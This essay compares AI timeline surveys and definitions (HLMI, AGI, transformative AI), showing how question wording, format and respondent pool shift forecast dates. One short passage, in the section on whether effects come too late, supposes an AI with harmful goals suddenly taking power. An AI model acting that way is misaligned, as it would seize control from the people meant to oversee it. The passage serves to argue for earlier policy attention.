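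The 2047 date is now old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace said the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts promised them again in its FAQ that October. As of May 2026, the results had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog, where the FAQ was still the latest post. Other groups have surveyed researchers more recently. In a survey covered by *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but this finding concerns policy rather than timelines.

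The "HL" in HLMI has also gone back to meaning "human-level". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier survey in which volunteers predicted AI progress in 2025, with 413 of them on its leaderboard. It defines HLMI as AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task, and the forecasters' median date for HLMI was 2030. The AI Futures Project points out that these forecasters were about right on benchmark scores, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030.

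Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy about the next year's benchmarks therefore gives little reason to prefer 2030 to a later date for HLMI.

### Testing one machine against four definitions

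A hypothetical program called Scribe has no body. It works as well as a typical person in 300 of a country's 500 professions. Those 300 are all desk jobs, and together they employ 40% of the workforce. Scribe can replace people in 99% of cognitive tasks, but it is worse than they are at writing jokes and calming angry customers. Running it costs twice as much as hiring someone.

Scribe is HLMI according to Sandberg and Bostrom, since 99% is "virtually all" on any ordinary reading. Whether it meets Müller and Bostrom's definition depends on whether professions are weighted by how many people work in them, which they regretted not specifying. Scribe can do most professions, but not the ones most people work in. It fails the AI Futures Project's definition because it struggles with jokes and angry customers. It fails AI Impacts' definition for the same reason, and because it can't do physical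 work and costs too much.

If an update made Scribe better than people at every cognitive task, it would be HLMI by the AI Futures Project's definition, perhaps years before it could meet AI Impacts' definition. A lower price would not be enough to meet AI Impacts' definition either, because somebody would still need to know how to build machines that can fit pipes and perform surgery.

AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence refers to "machines" in the plural, so thousands of specialised devices, each able to do a single task, could satisfy it together. Müller and Bostrom's definition requires one machine that can do most professions. Narrow machines could therefore meet AI Impacts' definition without any of them being general in Goertzel's sense. AI Impacts' definition is more lenient than Müller and Bostrom's in this respect, though it is the hardest to meet in nearly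 every other.

### The 2026 panel's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The AGI question in its April–May 2026 round has far more conditions than any of the HLMI questions. In short, to count as AGI, a commercially available system must beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a running cost of no more than five times that of human labour.

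The definition lets a system fall short on up to 10% of the tasks in an occupation, but the system must reach 90% in every occupation. Suppose there are 300 such occupations. A system that beats the professionals on 90% of tasks in all 300 is AGI. A system that beats them on every task in 299 occupations but on only 89% of a diplomat's tasks is not, even though it is more capable overall. The arrival date therefore depends on whichever desk job turns out to be hardest to automate.

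The cost limit is much looser. If a professional costs $60 an hour, an AI that does the same hour's work for $300 still qualifies. Few employers would pay that for work that is only somewhat better, so AGI could arrive under this definition with little immediate effect on jobs. The limit also ignores training costs and the wages of anyone who checks the system's work.

Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that a system had met these conditions, rather than when a system would meet them. A vote gives the institute a way to settle a question that no existing test can answer, but it also means that forecasters have to predict other people's judgement as well as the technology. Someone who is sure that AI will meet the conditions in 2035 might still answer 2038, to allow time for doubters to be convinced.

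Forecasts of votes are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel's earlier results, presented the share of panelists expected to agree with a statement as the probability that the statement would come true. The institute revised the post after a reader who writes as titotal pointed out the mistake. The two figures can be very different, since a forecaster who is certain that 30% of a panel will vote for a scenario gives it no chance of winning a majority. The median expert's 80% in the 2026 results is a probability rather than a vote share, but it is the probability of a majority vote before 2100.

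The median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional on this vote happening. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These chances fall to 20% and 60% without the assumption.

A footnote to the institute's results instead defines the target as the first year in which an AI product on the market beats the best human results in nearly all non-physical work. A system that beats nine out of ten professionals but not the very best would meet the detailed definition but not this one. A system that beats everyone but costs ten times as much as a person would meet only the footnote's definition. The footnote also omits the panel vote and the fixed year for human performance.

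The Forecasting Research Institute does not reconcile the two versions in its results post. Panelists probably saw the detailed one, because the post presents it with the rest of the question, while the footnote reads like a loose summary. Anyone quoting 2050 should use the detailed wording, but the mismatch shows how easily a careful definition can lose its conditions when shortened.

The median expert on the same panel also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. That is 20 years before the panel's date for AGI, so these experts evidently do not think that long programming tasks are most of what AGI requires.

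The surveyed experts may have been too cautious about programming. The median expert expected that at the end of 2026, the longest programming tasks AI could complete would take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

### The surveys side by side

Most dates in the table are median responses. The dates for the AI Impacts surveys are the years in which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50%.

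| Survey | Target | Respondents | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, published 1973 | "Intelligence at adult human level" | 67 computer scientists | Unclear |
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" | 123 conference participants | After 2056 (middle answer) |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Third-grade exam; Turing test; Nobel-level research | 21 conference participants | 2030; 2040; 2045 |
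| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | HLMI: replaces people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 conference participants | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | 170 people from four groups | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Published AI researchers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same | AI researchers (738 in the whole survey) | 2060 |
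| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same | 1,714 AI researchers | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, on 2025 progress | HLMI: better than humans at every cognitive task | Volunteers (413 on the leaderboard) | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in every desk-based occupation, at up to five times the cost | Experts; superforecasters | 2050; 2047, if a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 |

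If definitions explained most of the differences, stricter targets would have later dates. In one comparison that fits, the date for HLMI rose from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2061 in the first AI Impacts survey, which had a much harder target. But the respondents also changed, from a group with many AGI enthusiasts to a broader set of AI researchers, so the share of the 21-year difference due to wording is unknown.

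In other comparisons, the more demanding definition unexpectedly has the earlier date. Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents gave 2050 for a machine that only had to handle cognitive tasks. Twelve years later, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047 for machines that could also do all physical work, and do it more cheaply than people.

The largest mismatch is between the two most recent surveys. The AI Futures Project's target covers every cognitive task, while the Forecasting Research Institute's allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. Yet the institute's date is 20 years later, even though its panelists answered after another year of rapid progress. The institute's other conditions could explain some of the gap, since a company might keep a capable system off the market and a panel might be slow to agree, but these delays seem unlikely to add up to 20 years. The more likely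 explanation is that people who volunteer to forecast AI benchmarks expect much faster progress than the institute's experts do, and the two groups would disagree even if they used the same definition.

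## Transformative AI: defining the machine by its effects

Most surveys have asked when machines will match people. Another approach is to ask how much machines will change the world, whatever their abilities. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

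Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that judged causes partly by how many people they affected and how deeply. He avoided comparing AI with humans because AI might transform the world while lacking many human abilities. In one of his examples, a system that reads scientific papers, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Comparisons with people also invite arguments about consciousness and emotion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that people ask questions such as "what if it can't love?", which have little to do with the technology's impact.

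Karnofsky admitted that his definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about the cost of human labour.
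- It could drive the transition directly, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

The condition about jobs compares machines with people, but it is more exact than the definition in OpenAI's charter two years later, because it fixes the year and measures "most" by either jobs or wages.

### How large a change?

Open Philanthropy later found that most people who read the short definition thought it meant a much smaller change. They had often heard that AI would bring a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually describes something far more modest. To show the scale it had in mind, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed these measures much more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

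Other writers have deliberately used the term for smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed three levels, all involving practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most areas, as electricity did. Only "radically transformative" AI brings change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, so this level is the closest to what Karnofsky called "transformative". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also quote a 2018 definition by Horowitz, under which transformative AI goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. That definition excludes a superintelligent machine even if it remade the world.

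In a 2020 report, Cotra took an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's to mean that the world economy grows ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is growth of about 32% a year instead of 3%.

Tom Davidson uses a similar threshold in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which also includes historical estimates for comparison. World output took about 223 years to double at the growth rate around 1820, and 33 years at the rate around 1913. Growth therefore became nearly seven times as fast, which is somewhat less than a tenfold acceleration.

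Measuring the rate of growth also rules out a loose reading of "comparable". By Davidson's figures, world output doubled five times between 1913 and 2019, but only about once during the first Industrial Revolution. Someone who went by total growth could argue that computers had already helped bring about a comparable transition. But a growth threshold would miss some of the changes Karnofsky wanted to include. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanent might change civilisation as much as factories did, even if the economy stagnated.

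### What counts as arrival

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky concentrated on one route to transformative AI, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is one or more AI systems that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. It wouldn't have to be AGI, because it could be bad at work unrelated to research. Karnofsky expects explosive progress, since these systems could find cheaper ways to make more systems like themselves, and those would find further improvements. But the definition sets no minimum speed-up, so PASTA could arrive without explosive progress if people automated research gradually.

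Cotra needed an event whose date she could estimate, so she imagined a single "transformative model" that would speed up growth tenfold if people used copies of it everywhere. She used the date when somebody could afford the computation to train it as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, and named ways this proxy could be wrong. A group of specialised systems might transform the economy before anyone could train such a model, or a lack of suitable training data might delay the model after the computation became affordable.

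Davidson separates how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact grows. He uses "AGI" for AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks, and weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the workflow would be profitable, and that an organisation could do so within a year if it made this a priority. "Transformative impact" requires an actual transition, such as a roughly tenfold rise in growth.

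*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. Its 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences received 164 complete responses. The questions asked when AI could feasibly do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human, and never used the term "transformative AI". Some questions were about many narrow systems working collectively, and others were about one broadly capable system.

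| Share of paid tasks | Kind of AI | Median answer for a 50% chance | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Narrow systems | 10 years | 2028 |
| 90% | Narrow systems | 25 years | 2043 |
| 90% | One broad system | 32.5 years | About 2051 |
| 99% | Narrow systems | 50 years | 2068 |
| 99% | One broad system | 50 years | 2068 |

The survey's date moves from 2028 to 2068 as the share rises from 50% to 99%. Only the 50% question matches the survey's threshold for transformative AI. A post by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the 2068 date as an approximate forecast for HLMI. That is a reasonable choice for comparison with other HLMI surveys, but anyone who took it as the survey's date for transformative AI would be off by 40 years.

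The respondents were also forecasting feasibility, although the definition requires AI to have replaced people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the study, by design, supports no conclusions about economic impact.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a company builds a model that matches the best human expert in every field. It could do 70% of the world's paid work, however that share is measured, at the same price as human workers. But the government bans its sale, the company runs only a few thousand copies, and the world economy keeps growing at 3%.

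Now suppose that no such model exists. One system designs materials, another designs drugs, and others plan factories. Together, these narrow tools can do 30% of the tasks people are paid to do. People still do the rest, including much of the research, but the economy doubles every two and a half years.

| Version | What counts as arrival | Expert-level model, barely used | Narrow tools, tenfold growth |
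|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016, short | A transition like the agricultural or industrial revolution | No | Yes |
| Karnofsky, 2016, detailed | Any of his three conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 questions | AI could do half of paid tasks | Yes | No |
| Cotra, 2020 | Software that would speed up growth tenfold if widely used | Yes, if wide use would have that effect | Yes, but her proxy could miss it |
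| Karnofsky, 2021, PASTA | AI can do all the work needed to advance science and technology | Yes | No |
| Davidson, 2023, transformative impact | An actual transition, such as roughly tenfold growth | No | Yes |

The narrow tools may be less realistic than the idle expert. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how AI speeds up research. The result depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the process. If AI designs a drug in an afternoon but the clinical trials still take five years, patients get it only slightly sooner. To transform an economy, narrow tools would have to be good at the tasks that cause the worst delays.

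General AI could face bottlenecks too. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. RAND simulated the economy in a "Tool World" of specialised systems and an "Agent World" in which AGI may emerge. The results suggest that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to economic growth. That would be a very large increase, but a tenfold acceleration would require about 29 extra points. People could therefore use AGI widely without it being transformative in Cotra's sense.

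### From an effect to a capability

The short 2016 definition describes an effect AI has on the world, while most later versions describe something AI *could* do. The change began in the same 2016 post, where Karnofsky used the detailed definition for predictions that needed more precision. Open Philanthropy then explained in a footnote that it was forecasting when developments in AI would more or less "lock in" the impact, not necessarily when the impact would occur. By analogy, the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. By 2021 Karnofsky was describing transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

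There were good reasons for the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included the word "potential" in their definitions because nobody can be certain in advance what effect a type of AI will have. Cotra wanted a definition concrete enough to estimate a median date for. But it is hard to check whether a model would transform the economy if everyone used it, at least until many people use it.

The change in definition can also move a forecast date without anyone changing their mind about AI. Suppose the computation for a transformative model becomes affordable in 2034, a company finishes training the model in 2036, most businesses use it by 2041, and growth reaches 32% in 2044. A forecaster who foresaw all of this could give 2034, 2036 or 2044 as the date of transformative AI, depending on the version of the definition.

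A forecast can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years, or by 2036. A team of forecasters quoted by Hadshar summarised his later view as more than 10% by 2036, but by then he was concentrating on PASTA, so the two forecasts are not quite about the same event.

A survey that followed a 2022 forecasting tournament gives the best evidence of how much the definition matters. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that powers a comparably profound transformation, and transformative AI as world output rising at least 15% above its previous annual peak. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but only 3.8% for transformative AI. The experts' medians were 25% and 16%.

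Karnofsky intended transformative AI as the less restrictive term, and thought that anything capable enough to be AGI would probably qualify. Most of these forecasters seem to have disagreed, at least when the test was rapid growth. When researchers put some of the superforecasters' other predictions into Cotra's model, it gave about a 35% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2070. That is nine times their direct forecast for rapid growth, but the comparison is rough because the researchers kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation was needed.

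Respondents gave inconsistent answers even when the definition was numerical. In a separate question that didn't use the label "transformative AI", they estimated the chance of the same 15% growth by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3% and the experts' was 10%, both lower than their answers for 2070. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline, so the label may have raised some people's estimates.

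### The same question, asked twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has answered the same question about AI's effects twice, first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that AI would reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture is at level 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans is at level 10 (the epoch).

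In 2026 experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The superforecasters' figures were almost the same. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so that changes in the panel's membership would not look like changes of opinion. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

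These changes are modest. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Still, neither new wording nor new panelists can explain the rise. Some people may have changed their idea of what a "technology of the century" is, because the scale relies on examples rather than measurable thresholds.

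Karnofsky's short definition corresponds roughly to level 9 and above, and the experts gave those levels a combined 35% chance by 2040. The same survey implies that the median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, so transformative effects look more likely here than AGI, the reverse of the 2022 result. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a mean and the second a median, and the AGI question also required a majority of the panel to agree that AGI existed. But panelists may well believe, as Karnofsky did, that AI could matter as much as agriculture without beating professionals in every desk job. They may also find it easier to give a high probability to "technology of the millennium" than to 15% growth.

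### Do effects come too late?

Davidson thinks impact probably matters more than capability, but he warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous. In an extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a system with harmful goals suddenly takes power. Growth figures would look normal until then, so a government that waited for them to change would have no time to act.

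That is a strong argument against waiting for the effects, but not against forecasting them. Open Philanthropy used its definition to decide years in advance what to fund. Cotra told Filan that the most important question was whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years. If so, it made sense to work with the researchers and institutions likely to build it. If it was at least 30 years away, slower projects, such as work with high-school students, would have been more attractive.

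A law that applied only once AI reached human level could also come too late. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that governments could irreversibly change policing and privacy just by using existing surveillance technology more widely.

Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety measures on capabilities, but also asking whether those capabilities change existing risks, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. This seems better than relying on capabilities or effects alone. A new hacking ability might justify precautions before anyone has used it, while an equally impressive ability at chess would not.

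## How question wording alone moves forecast dates

Comparisons between surveys rarely isolate the effect of a definition, because the respondents and the year usually change too. AI Impacts came closer by giving different questions to randomly chosen groups within one survey. In 2023, asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the forecast date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2116.

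### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which they called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked another 774 the same question about every occupation, calling this full automation of labor (FAOL). They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

AI Impacts had found similar gaps in its two earlier surveys. The table gives the dates for a 50% chance.

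| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that random assignment should have made the two groups similar. The gap can't come from people skipping awkward questions either. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question.

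Changing the question from tasks to occupations moved forecast dates more than most differences between kinds of respondent do, including the most striking one found in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America.

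The two dates should nearly coincide. An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of simpler ones, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. According to the LessWrong post, Katja Grace originally intended "task" to include whole occupations. If anything, FAOL should come slightly earlier, because some tasks don't belong to any occupation. The forecasts instead put FAOL decades later.

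Respondents may have read "task" narrowly, as a small, separate piece of work such as reading a scan or drafting a letter. They might then expect machines to do every such piece by 2047 but take much longer to combine them, notice what needs doing next and take over a whole job. Strictly, combining the pieces and noticing what comes next are also tasks, so the definition of HLMI includes them. But if respondents overlooked this, part of the gap reflects a real difference between the two events they imagined.

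The questions differed in more than whether they asked about tasks or occupations. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars or other disasters, which would make their dates later.

Fear of a disaster that stops AI progress probably explains only a small part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the published HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. For this fear alone to reduce that 80% to 50%, respondents would have to assign a 37.5% chance to a disaster that stopped AI progress for good (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Even a risk that high would hardly affect the early part of the forecast, yet when AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 10% chance,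 the median answer was 5 years for HLMI and 40 for FAOL.

Question order is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for it. Respondents who had just estimated 80 years for one occupation would contradict themselves if they then estimated 40 years for all occupations.

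Respondents were already giving late dates before the final question. In 2016, respondents from Asian universities expected HLMI in 30 years, but those who answered the occupation questions expected automating the job of AI researcher to take 109 years. For North Americans, the figures were 74 and about 124 years. AI research consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do AI research. Simply naming a demanding job seems to have led people to give a much later date.

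Having to name the hardest job may make the FAOL answers worse by biasing people towards late dates, or better by reminding them of obstacles that the HLMI group forgot. To find out, a survey could ask one group about HLMI after the same list of jobs and another about FAOL without the list. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical to compare results across years. All three surveys therefore combine the same differences between the two questions, so finding the gap three times doesn't help separate its causes. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for it.

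### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts ran another experiment at the same time, using two formats for every question about dates. In the fixed-years format, respondents saw a number of years, such as 20, and gave the probability that the event would happen within that time. In the fixed-probabilities format, they saw a probability, such as 50%, and gave the number of years within which the event had that chance of happening. Each respondent had the same format throughout.

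The format shouldn't matter to someone with a settled view, because answers in both formats are points on the same curve of probability rising over time. A person who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20" when asked how many years it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years.

The question format doubled the forecast time to HLMI. In 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years (about 2040) for respondents given fixed probabilities and after 34 years (about 2057) for those given fixed years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' forecasts. Both groups were asked about the same event, defined in the same words, so differences in meaning cannot explain the gap.

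Adamczewski also published the answers as respondents gave them, before any curve-fitting. These are the medians for 2023:

| | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

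Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years from the survey, but those asked how likely it was within 20 years gave a median of 30%. The gap between questions about tasks and questions about occupations appears in both formats, so neither wording effect is just a by-product of the other.

Researchers have found the same format effect elsewhere but don't know which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts averages the two. Averaging can distort comparisons with other surveys, though. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that other recent surveys of HLMI timelines had used fixed probabilities, which produce earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey was one of these, so part of the difference between its date of 2040 and AI Impacts' first date of 2061 may come from the format, along with the stricter definition and the change of respondents.

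Effects this large suggest that many respondents had no precise date in mind before they saw the question, which would not be surprising in a survey that takes about 15 minutes. The answers still have some value, because even the format that produces later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the previous year's combined forecast. But 2047 should not be treated as a date that thousands of experts had worked out.

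### One date from two questions

Articles that cite the 2023 survey tend to report only one of its two main results, the date for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 citing articles that Google Scholar listed. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Seven articles are too few to estimate how common this is, and Google Scholar does not list articles at random.

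Journalists can create the same impression even when everything they report is accurate. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives both dates in the article, but the headline mentions only tasks. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also gave only the HLMI date at first, because AI Impacts had not yet analysed the FAOL answers. AI Impacts warned that the figure was probably low compared with an overall estimate, but people can easily omit that warning when they copy the number.

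Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions into a single forecast. Since more people had answered about tasks, he resampled the answers about occupations to give the two questions equal weight. The result was a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

These dates also depend on how Adamczewski combined individual forecasts. He took the median, the middle respondent's probability for each year, whereas AI Impacts averages everyone's curves. The mean and the median can differ greatly when people disagree. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. If half of a group is sure that something will happen by a certain year and the other half is sure that it won't, the mean is 50%, although nobody thinks the chances are even. The published FAOL date of 2116 partly reflects such a split.

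Averaging the probabilities also makes FAOL's later dates extremely late. In the rerun of the original method, FAOL does not reach an 80% chance until 2843. Averaging the years instead would have been useless, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much surer that AI Impacts should have used more flexible curves. Its curves often could not pass through all three points a respondent gave, and in one case turned a 90% chance into 99.98%. But correcting this hardly changed the overall result, so poor curve-fitting doesn't explain the gap between tasks and occupations.

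An obvious objection to 2073 is that it combines answers about two different milestones and forecasts neither. It is 26 years later than the published date for machines being able to do every task (2047) and 43 years earlier than the published date for every occupation (2116). Also, only half of the answers assume that science will continue without disruption.

Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines different questions when it averages the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats. He argues that if it is wrong to combine answers that depend on wording, AI Impacts should have published those two formats separately as well. This is a fair point about consistency, but the two formats refer to exactly the same event, so averaging them at least produces an estimate for that event. The dispute is over whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event.

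It is hard to say which questions belong in the average. AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending those rates of progress gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Including this estimate would probably make the combined date earlier, and adding another question about occupations would make it later. The date therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the survey contains.

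A combined forecast still helps prevent cherry-picking, because people can't choose whichever of two dates suits their argument. It works best as a range, and Adamczewski would rather people quoted 2048 to 2103 than a single year. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so much on wording. The safest short summary is 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, with a note that the two dates should have been about the same.

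### A looser definition, but no earlier date

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 289 researchers about *human-level* machine intelligence (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They defined it as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This version of HLMI is less demanding than *high-level* machine intelligence, the target in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, because machines don't have to do every task or cost less than people.

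Loosening the definition from "every task" to "more than 90%" of tasks should have led to an earlier date, but the date for a 50% chance was 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey. (The 2016 date was originally 2061, but Zhang and colleagues recalculated it with their own method of combining forecasts.) The difference was not statistically significant. On its face, this suggests that researchers paid little attention to the change in wording.

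Another possibility is that researchers became more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, which would have hidden the effect of the easier target. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked the 352 people who had taken the 2016 survey the original high-level question again. They could match the answers of 49 people, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

If all researchers had made their forecasts 14 years later, as this group did, the 2016 date of 2058 would have become 2072 under the old definition. The new definition would then have made the date 12 years earlier. But the move from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant either, and 49 people are too few to support much of a conclusion. The group was also unusual, since only 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers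 from Asian universities tend to expect HLMI sooner. So the 2019 survey can't establish whether the definition mattered. Zhang and colleagues would have had to assign the two definitions at random to similar respondents to find out.

Asking respondents for the year when human-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, rather than for its probability by a given year, shortened the forecast time to its arrival by 57%, enough to turn 40 years into about 17. In a statistical model that also included respondents' backgrounds, question format was the only significant predictor of their dates.

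AI Impacts warns that much of the data from the 2019 survey is not directly comparable with its own because questions were reworded. A comparison is sometimes still possible, if the dates shift in the opposite direction from the one the new wording would suggest. For narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, the 2016 survey asked about feasibility. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when somebody would actually achieve the milestone and make it public, which can only happen later. Forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones still became earlier, by almost 25 years for the novel, and the new wording cannot have caused that. Had the dates become later, there would have been no way to tell whether researchers had changed their minds or were just allowing for the extra delay.

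### Three scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has also had a dispute about wording. In 2025 the institute described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI's capabilities at the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at that time as the best match for what had happened.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard objected that the panel's slow scenario was already very ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. The question had no scenario in which progress stalled and no "none of these" option. Bouchard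 feared that respondents would anchor on the slow scenario, treating it as the least that could happen and adjusting their expectations upwards.

One of the survey's researchers replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that the panelists could understand this. Some people had complained that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. The researcher added that the institute had to balance completeness against the survey's length, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

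This reply addresses the logic of the question but not anchoring, which can affect people who understand a question perfectly well. It also matters little whether the slow scenario was realistic, because an accurate scenario can be an anchor too. The panel's experts later proved too cautious about programming, so that part of the scenario looks less ambitious now than it did in 2025. The only way to measure anchoring is to give some panelists a different set of scenarios. Bouchard made this point by citing AI Impacts' 69-year gap, which few people would have predicted from either question alone. The researcher answered that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent, but agreed that framing matters and said the institute was testing its effects.

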